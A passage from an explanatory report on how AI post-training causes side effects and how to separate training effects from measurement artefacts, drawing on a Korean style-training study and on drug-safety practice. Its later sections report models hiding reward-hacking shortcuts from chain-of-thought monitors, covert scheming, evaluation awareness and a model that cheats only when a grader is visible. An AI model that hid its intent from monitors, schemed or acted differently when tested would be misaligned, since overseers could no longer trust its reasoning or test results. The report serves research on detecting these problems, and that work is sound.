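Most of these are not safety training, and reasoning models may be a harder case. Long reasoning depends on many steps going right, and a model that has learned to give short refusals may well reason less carefully. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists some of the remedies researchers have tried, including freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning and training on safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. The earlier survey singles out model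 merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, as especially effective against the capability loss from RLHF, but adds that a slight loss usually remained.

### Effects that recur and effects that vary

Overconfidence is the most predictable of the four side effects. It appeared in GPT-4 and in every pair of open models that Huang and colleagues tested, and both preference optimisation and verifiable rewards increased it. Its size depends on the training recipe and duration, but developers can reasonably expect some after preference training.

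Whether sycophancy will rise or fall is much harder to predict. The direction depended on the values in the judge's instructions, who supplied the preferences and which test the researchers used. Refusal differed most between providers, partly for reasons that may lie outside the model. Capability losses were often close to zero. The clearest exceptions were in small models, long training runs and reasoning models.

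Training can also change one of these four properties without changing another. GPT-4 became less calibrated but did no worse on exams, and the warm models became more sycophantic without refusing less. A developer therefore can't test one property and infer the rest.

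## Separating effects of the training from effects on the tests

Many of the changes described so far came from testing a model before and after training. That comparison can show that a score moved, but not that the method moved it. Roughly speaking,

$$\text{measured change} = \text{method} + \text{drift} + \text{chance} + \text{measurement}$$

Drift is the change that any fine-tuning causes, and chance is the variation between seeds. The measurement term covers differences in how the test worked on the two models, for example because they ran on different software or because training changed the kind of text the test scores.

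Subtracting the change in a control arm, such as the copies trained on secure code, corrects for drift. Repeating each arm with several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance, and varying the amount of training shows whether the effect grows with it. But if the training method itself changes the measurement, none of these designs removes that error, because the test works differently on the treated copies and the controls.

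### Control arms and seeds

Han uses most of these designs in a study of Korean response style and openly reports where they failed. The style training cut the median answer length from at least 1,329 characters to 152, and the share of answers with bullet points from 97% to almost none. Han also took 8,139 unanswerable questions about social groups from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. The original model answered 18.6% of them anyway.

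The table shows how much that rate changed, in percentage points, for four kinds of training answers. The first section compared the averages for the first two kinds.

| Training answers | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in the new, short style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Unedited (long) | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Unedited, but cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
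| Short, with doubts and questions kept | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

A before-and-after comparison would use only the first row, where the evidence is weak. KoBBQ builds its questions from a few hundred templates, so results on questions from the same template tend to change together. After Han accounted for this, two of the three style-trained copies were statistically indistinguishable from the original model.

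The second row makes the case much stronger. The two rows differ by 2.34 points, with an interval of 1.18 to 3.60 after the same allowance for templates.

That interval reflects uncertainty about the questions. Uncertainty about training runs is separate, and only three seeds per arm are available to estimate it. Six runs can be assigned to two arms of three in 20 ways, and two of those put the three highest scores in the same arm, so even a perfect separation like Han's gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. Four seeds per arm would allow 70 assignments and lower the smallest possible p-value to about 0.03. One more run per arm costs little when training a rank-8 adapter on 519 examples, but it could be prohibitively expensive for a company's full post-training run, so evidence about seeds will mostly come from smaller experiments.

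#### What the control arms could not settle

The rewritten answers were both shorter and differently worded, so either change could have caused the difference between the style-trained copies and the controls. Han built the third arm to separate the two effects, using the unedited answers cut to the length of the rewritten ones. Before seeing any results, Han wrote down how to interpret the third arm's score. A score in the range of the style-trained copies would point to length, one in the range of the controls would point to the rewriting, and one in between would be inconclusive. The score fell in between, so the test did not show which change was responsible.

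Shortening the training answers also removed many hedges and clarifying questions, which often come at the end. The share of answers with a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%. The copies trained on the shortened answers didn't learn to be brief and still wrote about 1,300 characters per answer.

The fourth arm kept the hedges in short answers, but its results differed completely across the three seeds, so it didn't settle the question either. Seed 2 alone would have led a researcher to report that such answers make a model less cautious, and seed 3 alone to report the opposite, with no reason in either case to doubt the result.

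Variation between seeds can also help in judging other differences. Han trained the last two stages of the pipeline, safety and financial disclosure, in both orders, and the two models differed by 4.83 points in how often they gave stereotyped answers. Retraining the safety stage with new seeds changed that rate by 1.5 to 1.9 points, depending on how Han counted unreadable answers. The order probably made some difference, but with only one run per order, the result needs follow-up.

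#### Keeping the test the same

Changes unrelated to training can alter test results by more than the training under study does. Storing one checkpoint's weights in a compressed format called NVFP4 raised its answer rate by 3.11 points, more than any of the style training runs did, although another compressed format made no detectable difference. Developers often compress a model before release, so comparing an uncompressed original with a compressed final version could make an effect of compression look like a side effect of training. Han retested the original model under the same settings as the trained copies before comparing them.

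Small choices in the test matter most when a developer has set a pass mark. Han wanted the safety-trained model to decline at least 93% of the ambiguous questions. Its rate ranged from 92.6% to 93.2% across ten equally reasonable orderings of the answer options, and it passed under two of them and failed under eight. Averaging over several orderings is better than relying on a single one.

### Graded amounts of training

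If an ingredient causes a side effect, more of it should usually cause a larger one. Developers can test this by keeping the total amount of training fixed and varying the share of examples that contain the ingredient. For instance, they can train copies of the model on data in which none, a third, two thirds or all of the answers are in the new style. Varying the number of passes over the data or the learning rate is a less clean test because it also changes the amount of drift.

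*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports an effect of this kind in two small models, which were trained on mathematics with a penalty for long reasoning and then given general-knowledge questions with a hint about the answer. The more the penalty had shortened a model's reasoning, the more often that reasoning honestly reflected the use of the hint, in a roughly linear relationship. The paper also reports that the models took more shortcuts.

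Showing that an effect grows with the dose, however, requires several distinct doses. Across Han's six style-trained and control copies, shorter answers go with more answering, with a correlation of −0.965 between the change in answer length and the change in answer rate. But three of the copies write briefly and three write at length, and the gap between the two groups makes up 93% of the range, so the correlation reflects little more than the difference between two averages. Within the style-trained group the pattern is reversed, and the copy with the longest answers had the largest rise in answer rate.

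Seeing no change at low doses of training isn't conclusive either. In the preference-training experiment with Mistral-7B, the first pass added almost no confident errors, but later passes added hundreds. Developers should include a dose at least as large as the one they plan to use. They can also remove an ingredient of the training and put it back to see whether the effect goes away and returns. Drug safety investigators use the same method as evidence about cause when they look into patient reports.

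### Splitting a change into answering more and answering differently

Stereotyped answers can increase either because the model answers more of the questions it should decline or because it chooses the stereotype more often when it does answer. Let $A$ be the share of questions the model answers and $L$ the share of those answers that are stereotyped. The share of all questions that get a stereotyped answer is then $S = A \cdot L$.

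Use 0 for the original model and 1 for the trained one. Adding and subtracting $A_1L_0$ gives

$$\Delta S = A_1L_1 - A_0L_0 = (A_1L_0 - A_0L_0) + (A_1L_1 - A_1L_0) = L_0\,\Delta A + A_1\,\Delta L$$

The first term is the part due to answering more or less often, and the second is the part due to a different mix of answers. For the first style-trained copy, Han's percentages correspond to these counts:

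| | Original | Style-trained, seed 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, out of 8,139 | 1,513 | 1,622 | +109 |
| Stereotyped answers | 1,304 | 1,405 | +101 |
| $A$ (%) | 18.590 | 19.929 | +1.339 |
| $L$ (%) | 86.186 | 86.621 | +0.435 |
| $S$ (%) | 16.022 | 17.263 | +1.241 |

The first term is $0.86186 \times 1.339 = 1.154$ points and the second is $0.19929 \times 0.435 = 0.087$ points, for the measured total of 1.241. The trained copy gave 109 more answers than the original model. If these had been stereotyped as often as the original model's answers, they would have added 94 stereotyped answers. The actual increase was 101, so the changed mix accounts for only about seven of them.

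The split is algebra and would hold for any model. It isn't unique, because adding and subtracting $A_0L_1$ instead gives 1.160 and 0.081, but the choice hardly matters here. The empirical finding is that nearly all of this copy's change falls in the first term. Han made 17 such comparisons between a trained checkpoint and the original model. In the 13 where the change in $S$ was statistically distinguishable from zero, the first term accounted for at least 93% of it. Across all 17, the first term ranged from −13.42 to +1.47 points, while the second never exceeded 0.45. All of these checkpoints started from one model and were evaluated on one test in one language, so other training could easily give a different pattern.

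A developer can use this finding to choose a remedy. If the model had become more inclined to choose stereotypes, the developer might need different training data about social groups. Since it mostly answers more often, teaching it to say that the text doesn't answer the question would remove most of the harm.

### Why a share of answered questions can mislead

The small second term does not prove that the model's underlying preferences stayed the same, because $L$ is a share of the questions that the model chose to answer, and training changes which questions those are.

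Han's safety stage, which followed the style training and used preference pairs about social groups, shows how badly this can mislead. The table sorts the 8,139 questions by how the model responded before and after the safety stage.

| Before safety training | Declined after | Stereotyped after | Against the stereotype after | Unreadable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined (6,519) | 6,421 | 11 | 0 | 87 |
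| Stereotyped (1,397) | 827 | 517 | 10 | 43 |
| Against the stereotype (223) | 168 | 7 | 30 | 18 |

Stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, so users would see far fewer of them. But their share of all answers rose from 86.2% to 93.0%. A developer who looked only at the share would conclude that the safety training had made the model more biased.

The share of stereotyped answers rose because the model stopped giving most of its answers, and those that went against the stereotype fell by a larger proportion, from 223 to 40. On the 564 questions that the model answered readably both times, 527 answers were stereotyped before the safety training (93.4%) and 524 afterwards (92.9%), so its choices on the same questions barely changed. This comparison is imperfect because the training also determined which questions are in it.

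A score that covers only some of a model's answers can be misleading if training changes which answers those are. A model that learns to decline hard questions will look more accurate on the ones it attempts, even if it knows nothing new. If a model refuses the mildest harmful requests first, the average harmfulness of the requests it still accepts will go up. Developers can guard against this by reporting how many answers and how many bad answers each model gave out of all the questions asked, then comparing the models on the questions that both answered.

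### Assigning length to find out what it explains

Han's style training also made the model give fewer useful warnings. Korean investment industry rules set out what firms should tell customers, for example that they may lose their principal. The original model gave 27.6% of the required warnings without being asked for them, and the style-trained model gave 6.1%, as measured by the stricter of two automatic detectors. The obvious explanation is that the style-trained model's answers were much shorter.

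Han first tested this by adjusting for answer length in a regression. The adjustment worked suspiciously well, even reversing the sign of the style's effect, and Han discarded it. Length is a result of the training, so a comparison at equal length compares the original model's unusually short answers with the trained model's unusually long ones. These are unlikely to answer similar questions.

The better design was to assign the length. Han instructed each model in the system prompt to write answers of about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, and compared the models by requested length instead of actual length. The table shows the style-trained model's rate of warnings minus the original model's, in percentage points.

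| Length requested | Looser detector | Stricter detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22.3 | −21.8 |
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

Most of the gap disappears when both models get the same instruction, and at the two shorter lengths the remaining gap is indistinguishable from zero. So the original model drops most of the same warnings when asked to be brief. Han notes that shortening answers is enough to reproduce most of the loss, but that this doesn't prove the style training caused the loss that way.

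Short answers can still include the warnings. A copy that Han trained to give warnings scored about 60 points higher than the original, even at 100 characters. The developer of a terse financial assistant could therefore keep its answers short and train the warnings back in.

This part of the study has one serious gap. For the disclosure tests, Han's software recorded the name of the model it had requested but didn't check which model the server was running. The median length of the answers differs by a factor of about 13 between checkpoints, so a complete mix-up is unlikely, but nobody can now rule it out.

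The experiment with length penalties did not assign the length of the models' reasoning, a weakness that Han avoided. Its trained models were more honest about the hints than the original models, even when compared on reasoning of the same length. But the original models' short reasoning may have come from easier questions, which makes the result less convincing.

### When training changes what a detector finds

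Han's two detectors look for the wording of the required warnings, one with strict patterns and the other with looser ones. The table shows how many warnings they found in 456 places where the rules require one. Agreement is the share of warnings found by the looser detector that the stricter one also found.

| Checkpoint | Looser detector | Stricter detector | Both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
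| Original | 166 | 126 | 112 | 0.67 |
| Style-trained | 64 | 28 | 28 | 0.44 |
| Prompted to give warnings | 449 | 429 | 427 | 0.95 |
| Trained to give warnings | 434 | 431 | 428 | 0.99 |

The choice of detector affects comparisons between models because the difference between the detectors isn't constant. Style training cut the number of warnings by 61% according to the looser detector and by 78% according to the stricter one. A control arm can't correct this, because the disagreement depends on how each model writes.

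A plausible reason is that a model trained on the official wording repeats it almost exactly, which matches any pattern, while a model that mentions the risk in passing matches only a loose one. Han suspected length was the cause, but agreement stayed about the same when Han varied the length within the original model or the style-trained one.

Comparing two detectors takes little work and needs no human labels, so developers could do it routinely, but it only warns of a problem. To find out which detector is right, people need to label a sample of answers from every checkpoint, which Han had not done. Labeling answers from the original model alone would not help, since the detectors' errors change as the model is trained. The same applies to AI judges, which produce many of the scores in research on side effects.

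### Training that reaches the model's written reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning, or have another model read it, to see whether it cheated. Training can directly make this check less reliable. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the model hide its intent.

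Google found the same problem in one of its training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for taking shortcuts that was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

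Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that shortcuts grew in line with the 26% figure. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. A monitor that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would show a 10% improvement, and one that searched the reasoning for words about cheating would show a 61% improvement, even though the cheating had got worse.

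Google also had an approximate control. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google could detect the problem only because it also measured the solutions themselves, which a change in the model's language could not disguise.

Anthropic has had accidents similar to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. Anyone interpreting a model's reasoning needs to know whether any part of training scored it, so the record of every training run should include this.

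Penalising only a model's final answers may still change what it reveals in its reasoning. lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, penalised models only for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated, and the admission disappeared from the reasoning as well. These were toy tasks, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the cheating was easy enough to need little or no reasoning, so the effect may be weaker on hard problems.

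A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model check the records of another for violations in a simulation. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why or said how many records the comparison covered, and in other studies reading the reasoning helped. But a training method that makes a model's explanations more persuasive could reduce the number of violations found even if the model commits just as many.

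### Training that makes a model recognise tests

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measured covert actions, which are deliberate attempts to withhold or distort information that matters to the task. The rate of covert actions in tests unlike those used in training fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

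The trained models also showed more evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts.

A simple formula shows how awareness can produce an apparent improvement. Let $q$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $m_a$ its rate of misbehaviour when it is aware of the test and $m_u$ its rate when it is not. The measured rate is

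$$M = q\,m_a + (1-q)\,m_u$$

Suppose $m_a$ is 1% and $m_u$ is 16%, and training raises $q$ from 20% to 80% without changing either rate. The measured rate falls from 13% to 4%, but users would see no improvement because they are not running tests.

The formula also limits how much of the drop awareness can explain. If awareness only ever lowers misbehaviour, o3's rate when unaware must have been at least 13% before training. For awareness alone to bring the measured rate down to 0.4%, the model would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests, since 0.4/13 is about 3%. That seems high, so the training probably reduced covert actions to some extent. The required share would be lower if the model was especially good at recognising the tests where it used to misbehave.

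A second result suggests that the benefit in real use is smaller. In conversations representative of ChatGPT's actual use, the training cut the rate of deception roughly in half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with a reduction by a factor of about 30 in the scheming tests. OpenAI warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the conversations are the better guide to what users would notice.

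OpenAI saw awareness rise after ordinary reinforcement learning for capability, so some of the increase may not come from the anti-scheming rules. Here too, a control arm of copies given the same amount of ordinary training would show how much.

#### Awareness can make a model look worse

Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better, so developers can't treat a test score as the best case. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 points. References to being tested appeared in their reasoning in 57% to 84% of the test runs and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

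Models' behavior depended on which test they thought they were taking. Models that correctly guessed they should respect the warning did so 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text, which would make ignoring the warning the right response, respected it 22.8% of the time. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, but the result means that a method that increases awareness of being tested could raise or lower a score.

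The test setting can also determine whether a side effect appears. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved as well as the ordinary version elsewhere. For example, it would help with a terrorist plot only if the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A developer who always showed a grader in tests would greatly overestimate the danger to ordinary users, and one who never did would miss the misbehavior.

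Developers can measure test awareness as a separate outcome. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* uses an AI judge to record how often the model seemed to know it was being tested. If the treated copies and the controls recognise tests equally often, awareness is less likely to explain a difference between them. However, this check relies on models writing down their suspicions. OpenAI notes that such reasoning may stop being visible as training continues, so it remains important to compare test results with behaviour in real use.

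### Whether alignment silences the signs of its own harm

Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) argues that alignment inevitably produces disorders in models and also suppresses the signs that would reveal them. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, compares these models to a patient who learns to explain exactly why his crime was wrong but remains as likely as before to commit another.

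The evidence comes from 262 simulations in which groups of AI agents, built on four commercial models, interacted with one another. In one series, a filter censored the agents' messages either visibly or invisibly, and group behaviour was usually more disturbed when the censorship was invisible. In the other, Fukui varied how elaborate the safety instructions were. The most elaborate version added a list of principles and told each agent to check everything it wrote against them. Under this version, the agents complied fully in public but expressed more conflict about complying in their private monologues.

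These experiments changed the prompts and the filter around finished models, so they did not compare copies of a model with more or less alignment training. The monologue result may also follow from the instructions, since an agent that has to judge each of its messages against a list of principles will naturally write more about whether it is complying. The 262 runs covered 42 combinations of conditions, about six runs each, so the largest effects Fukui cites are probably overestimates.

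The agents in the simulations also kept showing signs of distress, but the signs moved from their public messages to their private monologues, where Fukui could read them. A tester who read only the public messages would have missed them, which is a good reason to read both.

Fukui also cites the insecure-code experiment as a case of narrow alignment training that caused wider misalignment. But in that experiment, Betley and colleagues trained their model on deliberately harmful answers, which is close to the opposite of alignment training. The claim that harm is inevitable is also poorly supported. It would need evidence from many methods, and some methods in earlier sections had little measurable effect outside their target.

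The narrower claim, that training can hide evidence of the harm it does, is true of at least some training. In Google's run, cheating became more common while the model mentioned it less, as Fukui's argument predicts. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to train copies of a model with and without a given alignment method, then measure the harm both from what the copies write about their behaviour and from records of what they did. If the method hides evidence of harm, the aligned copies' writing will show less harm than the controls' writing, while the records will show as much harm or more.

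## How drug developers look for side effects before approval

Control arms can show whether training caused a change, but a developer first has to decide which behaviours to measure. Drug companies have a similar problem, because a new compound could disturb almost any part of the body. They begin with quick tests on isolated proteins, then test the compound in animals and finally in people.

### Proteins the drug is not meant to affect

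Most drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. Small-molecule drugs, the kind usually sold as pills, rarely bind to only one. *The Missing Enzymes* (Maciag and Karamyan, 2025) cites estimates of 6 to 12 proteins per drug. Secondary pharmacology is the search for the proteins a drug binds to unintentionally. A laboratory tests the compound against a panel of proteins linked to side effects and finds the concentration that produces half of the maximum effect on each (the AC50). A lower AC50 means the compound is more potent against that protein.

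Whether a potent effect matters to patients depends on how much of the drug reaches the protein. Developers therefore calculate a safety margin:

$$\text{safety margin} = \frac{\text{AC}_{50}}{\text{peak concentration of free drug in the blood at the highest approved dose}}$$

When the margin is near 1, a patient's blood contains enough of the drug to affect the protein. In *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations*, Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues (2023) evaluated 1,958 drugs using a set of 200 tests. Two of their results show why concentration matters. Sunitinib affected 51% of the proteins it was tested against, but so little of it circulates freely that only its intended target had a margin of 10 or less. The antibiotic cefepime showed no activity at the usual cut-off in any test, but it reaches such high concentrations in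 the blood that six unintended effects could be relevant.

#### The 44-protein panel and its successors

*Reducing safety-related drug attrition* (Bowes, Brown and colleagues, 2012) draws on the practice of four large companies and recommends testing drug candidates against 44 proteins. The list has 24 receptors on cell membranes, eight ion channels, six enzymes, three transporters, two hormone receptors and one kinase (an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off).

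One of the ion channels is hERG, a pore that lets potassium out of heart cells so they can reset after each beat. A drug that blocks it delays the reset and can set off torsade de pointes, a rapid and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. According to Maciag and Karamyan, hERG is the only protein for which US and European regulators both require a test on every new drug. Drugs that act on the brain also need tests on proteins linked to drug abuse, and the company chooses the rest of the panel.

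The recommended panels have grown since 2012. The panel in *The state of the art in secondary pharmacology* (2024), based on an industry survey, includes 20 kinases instead of one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes*, report that companies now typically test 70 to 200 proteins, chosen mostly by hand from the literature and past experience. They propose a core panel of 500 proteins, selected using human genetics and pharmacology. They checked their selection against a database that may share some of its sources, so it is not yet clear whether the larger panel predicts more harms.

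A standard panel can also narrow what people look for. Maciag and Karamyan examined 85 published drug studies and found that one contractor, Eurofins, had run nearly 70% of the screens. One of its standard products is identical to the 2012 panel. The six enzymes on that panel appeared in 70% to 90% of the studies that tested any enzymes, while most of the other 125 enzymes appeared in only one or a few. Enzymes make up about 31% of the intended targets of approved small-molecule drugs but only 11% of the proteins in these screens.

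#### How well panels predict harm

Sutherland and colleagues checked 719 published links between a protein and a side effect against their own measurements and records of side effects in patients. They found no statistical support for 64% of the links. Those links may still be real, because few drugs affect some of the proteins, and the researchers estimated that most of the unsupported links had little chance of reaching significance with these data. The plain AC50 also predicted side effects better than the safety margin did, although the margin makes more sense in theory.

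In *The Translational Value of Secondary Pharmacology Assays for Nonclinical and Clinical Findings*, Rodas, Snyder and Racz (2023) compared panel results submitted to the FDA with organ damage in animals and found little or no correlation, with three exceptions. Panels may better predict changes in function, since a drug can disturb the heart's rhythm without damaging tissue. Still, a clean panel is weak evidence that a drug is safe, and a bad result is mainly a reason to investigate further.

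### Heart, breathing and nervous system

Tests on isolated proteins can't show how a whole body responds. The rules for the next step are in the European Medicines Agency's *Safety Pharmacology Studies for Human Pharmaceuticals* (2001), its edition of ICH guideline S7A. Before the first person takes a drug, developers normally study its effects on three vital systems, mostly in animals:

- **Heart and circulation:** blood pressure, heart rate and the electrical trace of the heartbeat.
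- **Breathing:** the rate, and a measure such as the volume of each breath or the oxygen in the blood. Watching the animals is not enough.
- **Nervous system:** movement, behaviour, coordination, reflexes and body temperature.

This core battery covers the functions whose failure kills fastest. The kidneys and gut can usually recover from a brief disturbance, so tests on them can wait unless there is a particular reason for concern. A company must justify leaving out any part of the battery. There are standing exceptions, such as some cell-killing drugs for patients with end-stage cancer.

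Several design rules make a finding of no harm more informative. The doses must go above the range that patients would take. If the test finds no harm, the highest dose should be one that causes moderate harm of some other kind, which shows that the animals didn't receive too little. Developers should also normally include a positive control, a substance already known to cause the effect, because a test that misses a known harm can't show that a new drug is free of it.

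The battery is a minimum, and developers are also expected to look for problems typical of the drug's class. The guideline's example is drugs for irregular heartbeats, which often cause irregular heartbeats themselves, as they did in the arrhythmia trial described earlier.

The battery's main weakness is that most of its studies use a single dose, so they can miss harms that take weeks to develop. Longer studies are required only when there is some reason to expect a delayed effect. The guideline has also not changed in 25 years. *Revisiting ICH S7A after 25 years* (Valentin, 2026) reports on a workshop that called for better use of secondary pharmacology and clearer criteria for when a change in function counts as harmful. The FDA (2026) scheduled another workshop for July to build support for reopening the guideline.

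### Choices that decide what a trial finds

People in a trial can report harms that are hard to see in an animal, such as low mood or a headache. The way researchers collect and count these harms affects how many appear in the results.

#### Asking or waiting

Researchers can ask every participant about symptoms or wait for participants to report them. Waiting is easier, but people may not mention a symptom that embarrasses them or seems unrelated to the drug. Asking produces more reports of minor ailments, including from people on placebo. Colcott, Guerin and colleagues (2024) found in *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* that 11 of 13 trials of MDMA combined with psychotherapy had mainly waited for participants to report symptoms.

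Some researchers record no harms because they assume there won't be any. Abdel Shaheed and colleagues cite a review of 249 trials of exercise for back pain, of which only 12 had measured harms systematically. In a trial of physical therapy, the researchers said they had not collected data on adverse events, although their own chart of participants showed 20 deaths. Nothing suggests that the therapy caused the deaths, but nobody can check without records. Alignment researchers may make the same assumption, because their methods are meant to make models safer.

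#### Naming harms in advance

A list of harms drawn up before the trial ensures that researchers look for the same things in every participant, but asking participants open-ended questions can reveal harms that nobody thought to list. The two most recent MDMA trials used both methods. They accepted any complaint and also monitored heart problems, suicidality and drug abuse, which the FDA had singled out.

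The definition of an adverse event can matter as much as the questions asked. In one of those trials, the general record of adverse events listed suicidal thoughts for 18 of the 53 people who took MDMA, but the special category listed only two, presumably because its threshold was stricter. Earlier MDMA trials had kept a separate list of expected reactions, such as anxiety and jaw clenching, which counted as adverse events only if they lasted more than a week. In those trials, adverse events were about as common with MDMA as in the control groups. The later trials counted every event, and the odds of one were 3.5 times as high with MDMA. The change in definition probably explains part of the gap, but the trials also differed in other ways. For example, some of the earlier ones gave the control group a low dose of MDMA.

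#### Grading severity

A count that treats a mild headache and a stroke as one event each is not much use. Many trials, especially in cancer, therefore use the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), published by the US National Cancer Institute. It gives specific criteria for each type of event, on a common scale:

| Grade | General meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, with no treatment needed |
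| 2 | Moderate, with some limits on everyday activities |
| 3 | Severe or disabling, but not immediately life-threatening |
| 4 | Life-threatening, with urgent treatment needed |
| 5 | Death |

Regulators distinguish an event's seriousness from its severity. An event is serious if, for example, it causes death, a hospital stay or lasting disability. A severe headache that passes by evening is usually not serious.

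#### Length of follow-up

Some harms appear only after long use. *Beyond Body Weight* recounts that the painkiller rofecoxib had reassuring short-term results, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after longer trials showed extra heart attacks and other clotting problems. Long follow-up can also make a drug look worse than it is. Abdel Shaheed and colleagues point out that many reports combine events from during and after treatment, including illnesses that began after the drug had left the body. They recommend reporting the two periods separately.

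### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL, the so-called good cholesterol. People with high HDL tend to have less heart disease, so a drug that raised it looked promising. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* reports the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 patients took a statin either alone or with torcetrapib.

| Outcome | Torcetrapib group |
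|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol at 12 months | up 72.1% from the start |
| LDL ("bad") cholesterol at 12 months | down 24.9% from the start |
| Systolic blood pressure at 12 months | up 5.4 mm Hg from the start |
| Rate of major cardiovascular events | 25% higher than on the statin alone |
| Rate of death from any cause | 58% higher than on the statin alone |

The organisers of the torcetrapib trial planned to follow patients for about four and a half years, according to *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*. They stopped it on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increase in deaths as 0.4 percentage points, or roughly 30 extra deaths among the 7,500 or so patients on torcetrapib. The 95% interval for the relative increase runs from 14% to 119%, so its size is uncertain,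 but chance is unlikely to explain it.

The rise in blood pressure was an off-target effect in the strict sense, because torcetrapib caused it by some means other than blocking CETP. *High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which don't have CETP. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that another drug, anacetrapib, blocks CETP in people and raises HDL without affecting blood pressure.

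The cause of the deaths is less clear. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes them to off-target effects on blood pressure, salts and the hormone aldosterone. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. Deaths were more common among torcetrapib patients with larger falls in potassium, which fits excess aldosterone. These comparisons are weak evidence about cause because they are between patients who happened to react differently. The investigators also could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

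*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that off-target harm can't fully explain torcetrapib's results, because it would have had to cancel a large expected benefit as well as cause the extra deaths. The calculation is crude because it only adds up percentages, but results from another CETP drug support the conclusion. Dalcetrapib raised HDL without raising blood pressure, and it didn't help patients either. HDL was probably a poor proxy for health, so torcetrapib may have had both a harmful side effect and the wrong target.

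Some of torcetrapib's side effects were much harder to detect than others. A trial with 900 patients was enough to find a 2.8 mm Hg rise in blood pressure, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. Detecting the increase in deaths took a separate trial more than 16 times as large.

### How far trial reports fall short

Published trial reports may omit even harms that researchers have recorded. CONSORT (the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist that many medical journals endorse, and in 2004 its developers added ten recommendations on harms. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) covers seven reviews that checked almost 800 trials against these recommendations. For some of the recommendations, the table shows the lowest and highest share of trials that met each one across the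 reviews. Where a review split a recommendation into parts, the range includes each part.

| Recommendation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Define the adverse events | 0% | 59% |
| Explain how the trial collected them | 0% | 89% |
| Describe how the trial analysed them | 0% | 76% |
| Report who withdrew because of harm | 30% | 72% |
| Say how many patients each figure is based on | 17% | 84% |

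Many of the high figures come from reviews limited to leading general medical journals, so they flatter the literature as a whole.

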